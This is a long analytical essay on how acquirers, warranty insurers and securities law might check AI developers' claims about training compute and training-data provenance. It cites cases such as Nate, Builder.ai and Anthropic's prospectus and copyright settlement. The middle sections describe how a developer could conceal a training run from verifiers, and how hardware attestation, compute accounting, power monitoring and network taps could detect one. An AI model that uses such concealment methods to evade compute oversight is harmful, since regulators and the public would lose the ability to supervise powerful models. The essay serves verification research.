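Warranty insurers want similar records. The Canadian law firm Fasken advises sellers to document the origin of their training data, their rights to use it, and how they developed and tested their models (*When AI meets RWI in M&A*). Its list does not include the total compute used in training.

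A buyer can check some of the seller's claims directly. It can test the model on questions the buyer chooses and compare the results with the seller's, or scan the seller's code for open-source components. These checks don't depend much on the seller's honesty. No comparable scan can list everything a model was trained on, so the buyer mostly relies on the seller's documents for data rights.

A buyer could ask for a "full disclosure" representation, in which the seller states that it has left out nothing important. This would cover an undeclared training run or a discarded test even if the buyer had not thought to ask about either. Insured deals rarely include one. Fasken's *Private M&A Deal Trends to Watch* (2026) summarises a study of more than 2,300 acquisitions by SRS Acquiom, a company that helps administer deals. In the latest figures, 95 per cent of insured deals had neither this representation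 nor a similar one modelled on securities law.

Sellers can also refuse to make narrower statements. In the same study, the share of deals with no representation about cybersecurity rose from 5 per cent in 2024 to 22 per cent in 2025. Fasken speculates that rapid changes in AI may have made sellers nervous about their exposure. If sellers can drop a representation that was nearly universal, they can probably resist a new one about training data.

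### How warranty insurers respond

Warranty insurers have started to ask more about AI. Mondaq's *AI use in the acquisition context* reports that underwriters now do some of their own AI due diligence on the companies being sold, beyond reviewing the buyer's reports. But the risks it describes mostly come from how a company's staff use AI, for instance to screen job applicants.

An insurer that still has doubts can narrow the cover. If the buyer's investigators find one doubtful dataset, the insurer may exclude losses from that dataset alone. Fasken expects broader exclusions where the investigation is incomplete, perhaps for any loss from the development, use or performance of the company's AI. It also thinks some insurers may adopt a standard AI exclusion across all their policies. Exclusions have begun to appear, including the copyright exclusions that Lockton reports.

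These exclusions can leave the buyer with the whole loss. Suppose the $500 million company from the earlier example is an AI developer, and pirated books in its training data cost the buyer $30 million. A policy without an AI exclusion would pay $27.5 million, and one with a broad exclusion would pay nothing.

Buyers also learn more from a narrow exclusion than from a broad one. If an insurer excludes one dataset, the buyer can infer that somebody looked at the data and found a reason to worry. An AI exclusion that the insurer puts in every policy gives the buyer no information about the seller.

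Insurers could also respond by raising the retention, the part of a loss that the buyer bears. Gallagher's *Global M&A Insurance 2025 Review and 2026 Outlook* reports that technology and healthcare deals had the highest retentions in the UK and the European Economic Area, and attributes this to the deals' complexity. A higher retention gives the buyer a stronger reason to investigate.

If the insurer won't cover a risk, the buyer can ask the seller to bear it. Haynes Boone's *Addressing AI risks in merger and acquisition transactions* recommends indemnities, special escrows or price adjustments for AI risks that the buyer discovers. A seller that had to leave $50 million in escrow in case pirated books were found would have a good reason to look for them before signing. By declining to cover AI risks, warranty insurers could therefore make sellers' statements about AI more believable, because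 sellers would again be liable if those statements were false.

Sellers in insured deals, however, have become used to leaving little of the sale price in escrow. In the SRS Acquiom study, the median escrow for indemnity claims in 2025 was 0.5 per cent of the deal's value with warranty insurance and 10 per cent without it.

### The wider retreat from AI risks

Insurers are also limiting AI cover in policies that companies buy for themselves. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. They apply to general liability insurance, which pays when a business injures someone, damages property or commits certain other wrongs such as libel. The broadest version removes cover for all of these when they arise from generative AI. Because the exclusions are optional, their introduction does not show how many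 businesses have lost cover.

The American insurer W. R. Berkley went further in 2025 with an "absolute" AI exclusion for directors' liability, professional liability and fiduciary policies. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* reproduces the wording, which excludes claims that arise from anyone's actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI. A separate clause excludes claims over the policyholder's "statements, disclosures, or representations concerning or relating to Artificial Intelligence".

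The second clause would exclude "AI washing" lawsuits, which shareholders have begun to bring against companies for allegedly exaggerating what their AI could do or how much they used it. A developer with this exclusion in its directors' policy would have no cover if shareholders sued it over allegedly false claims about its training compute, data or safety tests.

As with warranty insurance, this means the company and its directors would have to pay for their own false statements, which should make them more careful about what they say. But it also means the insurer would lose nothing if the statements were false, so it would have no reason to check them.

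The National Law Review article predicts disputes over the definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs. It also advises companies to answer insurers' questions about AI carefully, because an answer can soon become out of date. A statement about a finished training run doesn't go out of date, since the facts no longer change.

### Insurance made for AI

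Some insurers are retreating from AI, but a few companies already sell dedicated cover. In September 2026, CSIS proposed four government measures to strengthen the AI insurance market.

Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. Suppose a supplier guarantees that its software will misread no more than 5 per cent of a customer's invoices. Munich Re's specialists examine the software and its test results, then agree on a threshold. If the software later makes too many errors, the insurance pays some or all of what the supplier owes under its guarantee.

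Armilla, a company in Toronto, assesses AI systems and arranges cover from insurers at Lloyd's, the London insurance market. When the product launched in 2025, the Financial Times gave the example of a chatbot that answers correctly 95 per cent of the time when Armilla assesses it, but later only 85 per cent of the time. The policy could pay for the resulting losses.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), where Trout works, focuses on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. It links insurance to a standard called AIUC-1. An auditor checks a company's safeguards, and testers try to make its agent leak data, give false answers or break its rules.

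These products mainly concern how an AI system behaves in use. Insurers can measure that behaviour repeatedly. If software makes 500 errors on 10,000 test invoices, the measured error rate is 5 per cent, and the usual margin of error is

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the measured rate and n the number of tests. Here the margin is about 0.4 percentage points. The insurer can be fairly confident that the true rate is between 4.6 and 5.4 per cent, provided that customers' invoices resemble the test invoices. It can then set a threshold and a premium on that basis.

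Such tests reveal little about how a model was trained, since a model trained on pirated books may read invoices just as accurately as one trained on licensed books. Many companies that buy AI insurance build their products on another developer's model, so they could not tell the insurer much about how that model was trained even if asked.

A hospital buying an AI product has good reason to prefer one that an insurer has tested and backed. But that backing isn't evidence for the developer's claims about where its data came from or how much compute it used.

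### Investors who believed false claims

A product can work well and still give a false impression of the technology behind it. Nate, an American shopping app, for example, offered to complete purchases on any retailer's website. Its founder, Albert Saniger, raised more than $40 million from investors after telling them that AI could do this without human help except in unusual cases. Federal prosecutors charged him with fraud in April 2025, alleging that workers, mostly in the Philippines, completed the purchases by hand and that the automation rate was effectively zero.

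An investor who tried Nate's app would have seen the purchases go through, but not whether software or a person had filled in the form. The company's internal record of its automation rate would have been a better check, but prosecutors allege that Saniger restricted employees' access to it.

In 2022, the news site The Information reported that people had handled between 60 and 100 per cent of Nate's transactions during 2021. By then, investors had already put in most of their money. Nate ran out of cash in early 2023 and sold its assets, leaving the investors with almost nothing.

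Builder.ai, a London company, promised to make building an app almost as easy as ordering a pizza, with help from an AI assistant called Natasha. In 2019, when the company was still called Engineer.ai, The Wall Street Journal reported that human engineers did much of the work the company attributed to AI. A former executive had made similar allegations in a lawsuit.

These warnings were public, yet Microsoft and the Qatar Investment Authority invested in 2023. By then the company may have had more real AI than in 2019. Former employees told the software writer Gergely Orosz that the company did build AI tools, so a popular story that 700 Indian engineers had pretended to be Natasha seems to be wrong.

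Builder.ai collapsed in May 2025 over its revenue figures. After a change of chief executive, it cut its estimate of 2024 revenue from about $220 million to about $55 million, and a lender then seized most of its cash. Accountants could check the reported sales against customers' payments, but investors had no such simple way to measure how much of an app was built by AI.

Both companies were raising money rather than selling the whole business. Investors who buy a small stake usually do less due diligence than an acquirer and don't gain control of the records afterwards. An acquirer would have had a better chance of finding the truth, but perhaps only after paying for the company.

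### The share prospectus as a check

A company that sells shares to the public faces stronger liability. In the United States, it must file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, which includes the prospectus for investors. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue without proving that anyone lied if the registration statement misstated an important fact, or omitted one that the law required or that was needed to avoid misleading them.

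The company can be liable even for an honest mistake, so founders would not protect it by never asking where their engineers got the books used for training. The directors and the investment banks that sell the shares can avoid liability, but they must normally show that they investigated reasonably and had good reason to believe the statement. For accounts certified by an auditor, they only need to show that they had no reason to doubt the accounts.

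In *Escott v. BarChris* (1968), a federal court in New York held that this investigation must include a reasonable attempt to verify what the company tells the banks. The banks' lawyers had asked sensible questions of the managers at BarChris, a bowling alley builder, but accepted many of the answers without reading important contracts and minutes. After the telephone company WorldCom collapsed, banks that had sold its bonds paid about $6 billion to settle claims that they had missed warning signs.

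A bank can also lose far more than a warranty insurer. Section 11 generally caps its liability at the total price of the shares it sold to the public. A bank that sold $500 million of shares could owe up to $500 million, ten times the limit of the warranty policy in the $500 million purchase. No auditor certifies an AI developer's data sources or compute total, so the banks could not rely on an auditor's certification if the prospectus contained a statement about either.

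That last condition is a serious weakness, because a developer need not publish a compute total just because outsiders want to know it, and it can describe its data in broad terms that are hard to prove false. Investors can recover only what they lost on the shares, which leaves out any harm to the public, and defendants can reduce the damages by showing that the price fell for another reason. Investors also have at most three years to sue under section 11, so they cannot use it against a falsehood that stays hidden for longer.

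### Anthropic's filing

In a recent example, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, submitted a confidential draft of its registration statement in June 2026 and made a version public on 26 October. The risk section runs to 90 pages (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). Anthropic tells investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026).

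Anthropic also warns that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026). A single insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe incident (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). One insurer's head of cyber cover called the warning "a signal" (Matthew Sellers, *Anthropic's IPO warning on AI catastrophe risk is "a signal"*, 2026).

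The warning describes what could happen and does not measure insurers' capacity. Section 11 gives companies a strong reason to list every serious risk, because investors can sue if a company omits one, and much less reason to understate how bad things could get.

Anthropic also disclosed costs it already faces, including uncapped indemnities, rising prices for directors' liability insurance, and a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that insurance did not fully cover (Matthew Sellers' *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (2026)). Uncapped indemnities could make Anthropic more careful, since it would bear the losses itself.

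Anthropic's prospectus is mainly for people who might buy its shares. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the company devotes so many words to investors' risks and says little about everyone else's. This is largely because the law makes the company answerable to buyers of its shares. A regulator or a hospital can read the same prospectus but has no claim under section 11 if it is wrong.

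Limited capacity would also affect warranty insurance if someone bought a leading developer outright. For a company worth $500 billion, the usual limit of 10 per cent would be $50 billion, fifty times the $1 billion of cover in the very large deal that DeMartini and colleagues describe. Insurers could offer a much smaller limit, but a policy with $1 billion of cover would pay at most 0.2 per cent of the purchase price. Developers could perhaps form their own mutual insurer.

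## Could insurers or buyers assure compute totals as well as hardware attestation could?

The buyer of an AI developer gets far better evidence about training compute than an outsider does. It can read invoices and logs, question engineers and count chips. It can then use this evidence to estimate a model's total compute in two ways and check whether the estimates agree.

### Checking a declared total

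Suppose the developer says it trained its main model on 20,000 chips for 90 days. Each chip can perform at most 10¹⁵ operations per second, and the run reached 40 per cent of that speed. There are 7,776,000 seconds in 90 days, so the total is

20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The developer also says that the model has 400 billion parameters and that it trained on 26 trillion tokens. Six operations per parameter per token gives

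6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (2.6 × 10¹³) ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The two estimates agree, but the first depends heavily on the utilisation figure. At 35 per cent the hardware total would be 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and at 50 per cent it would be 7.8 × 10²⁵. The buyer can narrow this range with the developer's records. The table's price of $2 per chip-hour and power draw of 700 watts per chip are illustrative.

| Record | What it should show | What it helps to check |
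|---|---|---|
| Cloud invoices | 43.2 million chip-hours, costing about $86 million | Number of chips and length of the run |
| Chip purchases, if the developer owns the chips | 20,000 chips delivered before the run began | Number and type of chips |
| Power use | About 30 gigawatt-hours for the chips alone | Whether the chips were busy for 90 days |
| Job logs | About 3.3 million tokens per second on average | Utilisation and number of tokens |

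Invoices are the best evidence of chip-hours because the cloud provider has its own copy, although some providers also own shares in the developers they serve. Of the records in the table, only the job logs show much about utilisation, and they come from the developer.

Training software can miscount operations even when nobody has tampered with it. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) compares the utilisation that training software reported with readings from counters inside the chips. Where the two differed most, the cause was an error in the software's count. In one job on 288 chips, the program Megatron-LM counted operations as if parts of the model handled data four times as wide as they did. After engineers corrected a different error, the software reported about 18 per cent utilisation for similar jobs on 1,536 chips, almost the same as the counters. A buyer should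 therefore ask for the counter readings as well as the software's total.

Those jobs also show how far utilisation can fall below 40 per cent. At 18 per cent, the 20,000 chips would have performed only 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The number format also affects the total, since many AI chips run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones.

The estimate from parameters and tokens can also be wrong. The European Commission offers that formula for some "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token, but many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. If the 400-billion-parameter model used 100 billion for each token, its true total would be about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a quarter of the estimate.

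The contract also has to define what the total includes. Under the Commission's guidelines, a provider can leave out compute it used for evaluations, exploratory research, or training a larger model whose outputs it then used to train a smaller one. An honest developer's invoices can therefore show many more chip-hours than its declared total seems to require.

### How a hidden run could escape the buyer

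Once the buyer knows the chip-hours, it can work out what utilisation would make the two estimates agree. This is a useful check on the developer's account, but a false account can still look plausible. Suppose the developer trained on 26 trillion tokens but admits to only 13 trillion. The estimate from the model then falls to 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches the hardware estimate if utilisation was 20 per cent. Some real jobs run at 18 per cent, so the buyer might well believe that the developer was just inefficient.

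The developer could also have done a separate run elsewhere. At 40 per cent utilisation, 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 6.9 million chip-hours, which would cost about $14 million at $2 each. That is 1.4 per cent of the computing budget of a developer that spends $1 billion a year on it. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates billing records as ready to use for monitoring, but points out that each provider sees only its own customers' use and can't see what a developer runs on its own chips.

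The buyer's accountants can check whether payments and bank statements are consistent. Baker and colleagues treat financial audits as a supplement to stronger methods because a company can forge documents. They add that forgery is harder when employees might report it.

A large training run usually involves many employees. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini models. A buyer who interviews engineers separately might hear about a project that managers left out. But a developer could limit a secret run to a small, loyal team, and Baker and colleagues expect that automation could reduce the number of people involved.

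A buyer with enough access can become fairly confident that the declared run happened roughly as described, but has much weaker grounds for believing that no other run contributed to the model.

### What a signed report from a chip proves

Hardware attestation would let a verifier rely less on the developer's own records. Nvidia's H100 chip already has the basic parts for this. Nvidia fuses a secret key into each chip during manufacture, and the chip checks at startup that its firmware, the low-level software that controls it, has a valid signature.

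The chip then computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. It puts the hash in a report and signs the report with its secret key. A verifier, such as the buyer's technical adviser, checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved software. The verifier can also send a random number for the chip to include in the new report, so that the developer cannot reuse an old one.

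A valid attestation report shows that a genuine chip was running known software at a particular time, but it does not contain a compute total. To get one, the approved software would have to record how much each job computed, and the chips would have to sign certificates linking the finished model to those jobs. Baker and colleagues sketch such a system and note that a limited version is already open source. They also suggest that each chip keep a permanent count of its certificates, so a verifier would notice if the developer deleted one.

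Nvidia and other companies sell attestation mainly to protect customers' data from whoever operates the hardware. A verifier of compute totals must also guard against the operator, since the developer may own the chips and control the building. Attackers with physical access have defeated the protections of secure hardware. Manufacturers often cannot repair flaws in chips they have already sold, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

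Scale has been another obstacle. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) said that the secure mode of existing AI chips did not yet support jobs spread over several chips, although Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. Ansari repeated this claim in April 2026 but relied on the same 2025 work, so it may be out of date.

Attestation cannot verify the compute used in a training run that finished before anyone set it up, because the chips signed no record of the run. Most buyers today face this problem. They could install attestation after the purchase, but it would cover only models trained later.

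### Accounting for every chip-hour

To rule out a hidden run, a verifier has to know what all the chips were doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes compute accounting as keeping a register of chip activity, checking it, and showing that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. The table shows a hypothetical register for the 20,000 chips over a year.

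| Use | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Declared training run | 43.2 million |
| Answering customers' requests | 92 million |
| Smaller experiments | 28 million |
| Repairs and idle time | 8 million |
| Unaccounted for | 4 million |
| Total | 175.2 million |

At 50 per cent utilisation, the 4 million unexplained chip-hours could produce 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If every other line is correct, nobody used these chips for a hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

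A small error in one line could change that conclusion. Suppose the developer reported 40 per cent utilisation for the declared training run, but the run actually reached 50. It then needed only 34.6 million chip-hours, which left another 8.6 million for a hidden run of about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier assume declared work ran at close to the highest achievable efficiency. A developer could then no longer pass off hidden work as inefficiency. But an honest developer that reached only 40 per cent would seem to have 8.6 million chip-hours missing. The verifier could help the developer improve its efficiency, perhaps with compensation, though it would be unusual for a buyer to offer this before a sale.

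Power sensors can provide a separate estimate of how much computation the chips did. However, chips often repeat operations during training, because recomputing an intermediate result can be more efficient than storing it. The European Commission does not require providers to count this recomputation. A developer could therefore correctly declare 10²⁵ FLOP even though its chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. Another developer with the same declaration and readings might have recomputed nothing and used the extra 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a hidden run.

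A verifier should accept only a limited amount of recomputation. Repeating the whole forward pass, in which the model makes its predictions, adds only about a third to the total. A developer whose chips performed 50% more operations than it declared would need another explanation, such as work it repeated after a crash. The verifier could cap the ratio of actual to declared operations, but Baker and colleagues warn that banning recomputation altogether would make training substantially less efficient.

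Sensors might also detect training by the rhythm of its power draw. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) uses a statistical test to distinguish a site doing its declared work from one that has replaced some work for customers with training. It models training as a pattern that repeats between 0.5 and 1.5 times per second. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses electrical measurements from an Nvidia H200 chip, including recordings of training hidden inside declared work for customers. Tests on a chip are a sensible start, but a verifier would need similar evidence from a large site whose operator was trying to deceive it.

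The largest line in the register is customers' requests, so it would be a natural place to hide training. A verifier can check it by re-running a random sample of the recorded answers. If a fraction p of the records is false, the chance that k checks find at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate that 3,200 checks would have a 96 per cent chance of exposing false records if one in a thousand were false. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) estimates that recomputing 3,200 samples from a large model would take about 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations. That is roughly a hundred-thousandth of a day's computing at the scale of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models.

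These checks can show that the declared model produced the recorded answers. The verifier still has to work out how many chip-hours the answers needed. Training is harder to check this way, though a verifier could replay parts of a run.

### Network taps

A hidden run is of little use if its results can't leave the data centre. Cankaya and colleagues propose placing taps on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The taps would compute hashes of all the traffic and give them to the verifier, while the developer kept the data. The verifier could then pick some hashes at random and ask for the matching data, which a secure facility would examine without revealing it to the verifier.

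If the developer sent a secret model out through a tapped cable, it would have to explain the traffic. If it instead kept the model inside and sold access to it, the model's answers would not match the declared model's when the verifier re-ran them. The design also removes ways to hide a message, such as in the exact timing of data packets.

Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. They have published a specification but no finished device. The scheme also depends on someone monitoring the site for secret connections, and it does not cover data centres the developer has not declared.

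Taps between the chips could give more direct evidence of what the chips were computing. But Baker and colleagues estimate that the data from a single tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less, so the taps could keep only samples. Nobody has yet worked out how to show from such samples that a cluster ran only the declared program.

Scher and Thiergart suggest a simpler measure, slowing the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips could have fast internal links and a slow link to everything else, enough for sending text to customers but not for the updates that chips exchange in large training runs. This would probably need only minor changes to existing equipment, but it may not work for long because training methods that need little communication are improving. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across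 continents at ordinary internet speeds.

### The guarantee processor

Petrie and colleagues propose a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, a design that puts a second processor next to each AI chip or small group of chips. This guarantee processor would handle all data and instructions going in and out of the AI chip. A tamper-proof enclosure would surround both processors and erase their secret keys if anyone tried to open it.

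The guarantee processor would issue a signed receipt recording the number of operations in each piece of work. Other guarantee processors could then add up the receipts. In the 90-day run, each of the 20,000 chips would contribute about 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, and the final receipt might show only that the model took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. A regulator could check that claim without learning the exact total or anything about the model's design.

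The receipts would have to track each intermediate result from chip to chip so that no operation was counted twice. The processors would also have to stop a developer from bringing in work done elsewhere and labelling it as training data. Petrie and colleagues think this is probably solvable. The developer could then use the same method as compute accounting, with better measurements, to show that no hidden run took place: it would present receipts that add up to all the computation its chips could have performed.

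In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Petrie and colleagues were more cautious, writing that strong physical security and sophisticated checks "could take several years". In April 2026 Ansari still classed FlexHEG as needing research and development, a category for plausible ideas without working prototypes.

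### Records or hardware?

The table compares the kinds of evidence as they stood in 2026.

| Evidence | What it can show | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company records and interviews | The declared run is plausible | Available now | The developer may leave something out |
| Hardware attestation | Known software ran on a genuine chip | On sale for data security, unproven for compute totals | The operator may tamper with the chip |
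| Compute accounting | Too little capacity remains for a hidden run | Methods on paper, some sensor tests | Uncertain utilisation and recomputation |
| Network taps | Traffic matches the declared work | Published design | Secret connections |
| Guarantee processor | A signed total across many chips | Early designs | Years of development |

For a run that has already finished, a careful buyer can currently do better than hardware attestation, because records of the run usually exist, while signed compute totals do not. If the hardware methods mature, they could provide much stronger evidence that no run was hidden. But a chip without the new equipment would produce no receipts, so the verifier would also have to know where all the developer's chips are.

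Much of the hardware research assumes that one government is trying to deceive another, which is a harder problem than a company sale. Ansari distinguishes commercial cheats from states and argues for equipment that reveals tampering rather than equipment that nobody can break. Scher and Thiergart stress that physical access can often substitute for immature technology, and an acquirer can insist on access before it pays.

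A warranty insurer would probably add little to the buyer's due diligence, because its underwriting fee would not pay for a technical examination of 20,000 chips. It could refuse to cover the compute total unless the developer supplied signed receipts, but it would have reason to insist on them only if it stood to lose money over a false total.

### Who loses money if the total is too low?

Suppose the seller of the $500 million company represented that its main model took 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, when the true figure was 1.2 × 10²⁵. The model still works as well as it did when the buyer tested it, customers pay the same for it, and the cloud provider has already been paid.

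The buyer may still lose money because the true total is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk, which brings extra duties. If complying with them costs $2 million a year and the buyer paid ten times earnings, it overpaid by $20 million. A policy that covered the whole loss would pay $17.5 million after a retention of $2.5 million. A regulator might also impose a fine, which the buyer could recover only if both the policy and the law allowed it.

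This loss depends on whether the declared and actual totals fall on opposite sides of the threshold, and has little to do with the size of the gap between them. If the seller had declared 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for a model that took 3 × 10²⁵, the same EU duties would have applied, and the buyer would probably have lost nothing. A large acquirer that already performs these duties for its own models might also have few extra costs.

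The buyer might not want to report the falsehood. To claim on the policy, it would have to prove that the model it now owns is above the threshold, which could bring new duties and perhaps a fine that it could avoid by keeping quiet. A buyer who finds $3 million of missing costs in the accounts has no comparable reason to stay silent. Some buyers would still report the true compute total, since concealing it would make them responsible for the breach.

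Warranty insurance does not cover the losses of the people with the most reason to worry about an understated compute total. A regulator might fail to supervise a dangerous model, and the public might suffer the consequences. Rival developers might lose business to a company that avoided the cost of complying.

When the buyer's own loss is close to zero, the insurer has little to insure and almost no reason to check. Better attestation would not change that, because detecting falsehoods more reliably matters to an insurer only if they lead to payouts.

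### When a false total costs the buyer money

An overstated total is a more familiar problem. Suppose the seller claims it used 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for its main model but used half of that. The buyer would get the result of 21.6 million chip-hours instead of 43.2 million. At $2 per chip-hour, the missing computing would cost about $43 million.

That figure is only a starting point for measuring the loss. If the model performs as well as the buyer's tests suggested, the seller could argue that the buyer lost nothing, or even gained a more efficient training method. The buyer's claim would be stronger if the buyer had based the price on the cost of replacing the model, and stronger still if the seller had also overstated how many chips it owned, because chips have a market price.

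An overstated total can also harm customers who train the model further. Under EU rules, they become providers themselves if they add more than one-third of the original compute. If the developer declares 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the true total is 9 × 10²⁴, a customer that adds 4 × 10²⁴ will think it is below the limit of 5 × 10²⁴. The real limit is 3 × 10²⁴, so the customer has a provider's duties without knowing it. It could sue the developer if their contract guaranteed the figure, but the acquirer's warranty policy would not compensate it.

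A buyer that is paying for efficiency can also lose a lot of money if the seller understates its compute total. Suppose a start-up says its new method can train a model with a tenth of the usual compute, so the buyer expects each new model to cost $8.6 million instead of $86 million. If the start-up left most of the training run out of its total, each model the buyer had planned could cost over $77 million more than expected. The buyer would therefore have a strong reason to investigate, and it could try the method on a smaller model before agreeing to the purchase.

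Insurers and buyers therefore have a reason to check compute totals when the price depends on them. The records are also most useful when a seller overstates the total, because invoices for 21.6 million chip-hours cannot support a claim of 43.2 million. Regulators mostly worry instead that a developer used more computing than it declared. They would probably have to require hardware attestation themselves, since neither the buyer nor its insurer would gain much by paying for it.

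## Could they assure where training data came from?

When a developer makes a false statement about its training data, someone can usually sue. If it trained on pirated books, every copyright holder may have a case, and US law sets a range of damages for each book. Whoever buys the developer may become liable for those damages. Understating the compute used in training doesn't give anyone a similar right to sue. Data provenance is therefore the easiest of the three AI claims to insure. Intellectual property already accounts for more than a tenth of a year's warranty losses in Aon's latest figures.

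### The price of half a million books

In 2024 the novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic over its use of pirated books. Judge William Alsup ruled in 2025 that training a chatbot on copyrighted books was not illegal, but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of books from pirate websites. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, and another judge gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026).

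At that rate, 10,000 pirated books would cost the buyer of the $500 million developer $30 million. A policy with a $50 million limit and a $2.5 million retention would run out at 17,500 books, and Anthropic's settlement covered more than 27 times that many.

Most of these authors probably didn't know they had a claim. The settlement notice, *Bartz et al. v. Anthropic PBC notice*, told them that their books might be in Anthropic's datasets "without your knowledge". But three authors were enough to bring the case, and owners had claimed about 91 per cent of the books by final approval. Class actions therefore make false statements about data more likely to come out, and more likely to be expensive when they do.

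Sellers reported that Anthropic's insurance did not pay for the whole settlement. In October 2025, Semafor, citing the Financial Times, reported that some of the money would come from Anthropic's own funds. A directors' liability policy may well not have helped, since such policies often exclude intellectual property disputes (Abrams, 2025). Even a large policy would have left most of the settlement uncovered. Semafor put OpenAI's cover for emerging AI risks at up to $300 million, a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay, though that figure is disputed.

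Someone who bought Anthropic now would take on a known debt and some unknown ones. Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026) reports that the company's share sale in November made the final instalment of its copyright settlement due within 30 days. A warranty insurer would exclude that debt because it is already known. The unknown debts would come from claims the settlement left open. According to Ropes & Gray's *Anthropic's Landmark Copyright Settlement* (2025), authors gave up only claims about listed works and about Anthropic's conduct before 25 August 2025. They can still sue over other books or over what the model writes.

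### Uncertain facts and uncertain law

An insurer that covers a statement about training data may not know what the developer did or whether the courts will consider it unlawful.

American courts have not settled the second question. On 29 September 2026 the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had used case summaries from the legal database Westlaw to train a rival search tool. The court held that this was not fair use, the doctrine that allows some copying without permission. But it distinguished the tool from generative AI (*Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, The Rio Times, 2026), so the ruling does not decide whether developers may train chatbots on unlicensed books. Alsup thought they could, but a second San Francisco judge, in a case against Meta, said unlicensed training would be unlawful in "many circumstances" (Insurance Journal,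 2025).

Anthropic similarly told investors in its prospectus that copyright law on AI training "has not been authoritatively resolved", as quoted in *Anthropic's IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data*, from the newsletter ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld (2026).

The amount of damages is uncertain too, even when nobody disputes the facts. US law normally allows $750 to $30,000 per work without proof of any loss, and up to $150,000 if the copying was wilful. For 482,000 books, the total could be anywhere from $362 million to $72 billion. Fortune's *Anthropic reaches $1.5 billion settlement with authors in landmark copyright case* (2025) reported that a trial could have exposed the company to as much as $1 trillion, which is the top rate applied to about 6.7 million books.

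Legal uncertainty is harder to insure than factual uncertainty because it affects every policy at once. Suppose an insurer covers 100 developers for $50 million each, and each has a 30 per cent chance of a full loss. If the uncertainty is factual, such as whether an engineer at each company used a pirate library, the risks are largely independent. The insurer can expect about 30 losses, or $1.5 billion, and the total will usually fall within $460 million of that.

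Now suppose all 100 developers openly trained on unlicensed books, and there is a 30 per cent chance that the Supreme Court will rule against them. The expected loss is still $1.5 billion, but the insurer will pay either nothing or $5 billion. It has to hold enough capital for the worse case and charge for holding it. It also can't learn much about the odds from past policies, since there will be only one ruling. Tax insurers cover legal risks too, but their policies depend on many different legal questions.

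A future ruling cannot make a factual representation false, such as a statement that the developer downloaded no books from pirate libraries. The law still affects how much a false statement would cost, but Alsup ruled that the piracy was unlawful even though the training was lawful.

### Records a buyer could ask for

A buyer or insurer that wants to check the factual statement can start with the developer's records.

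| Evidence | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Licences and invoices | Someone gave permission for the listed works | Works not on the list, and licensors who did not own the rights |
| Collection logs | When and where software downloaded each file | Downloads outside the logged systems |
| Dataset hashes | The files have not changed since someone recorded the hash | Where the files came from, and whether training used them |
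| Staff interviews | Shortcuts that nobody wrote down | People who have left or have something to hide |
| Certificates | An outside body reviewed the developer's account | Data the developer did not mention |

Licences are easy to verify because the buyer can call the publisher. Collection logs are harder to verify because the developer runs the systems that produce them. An engineer who used a pirate library may have done so on a separate machine to keep it out of the logs.

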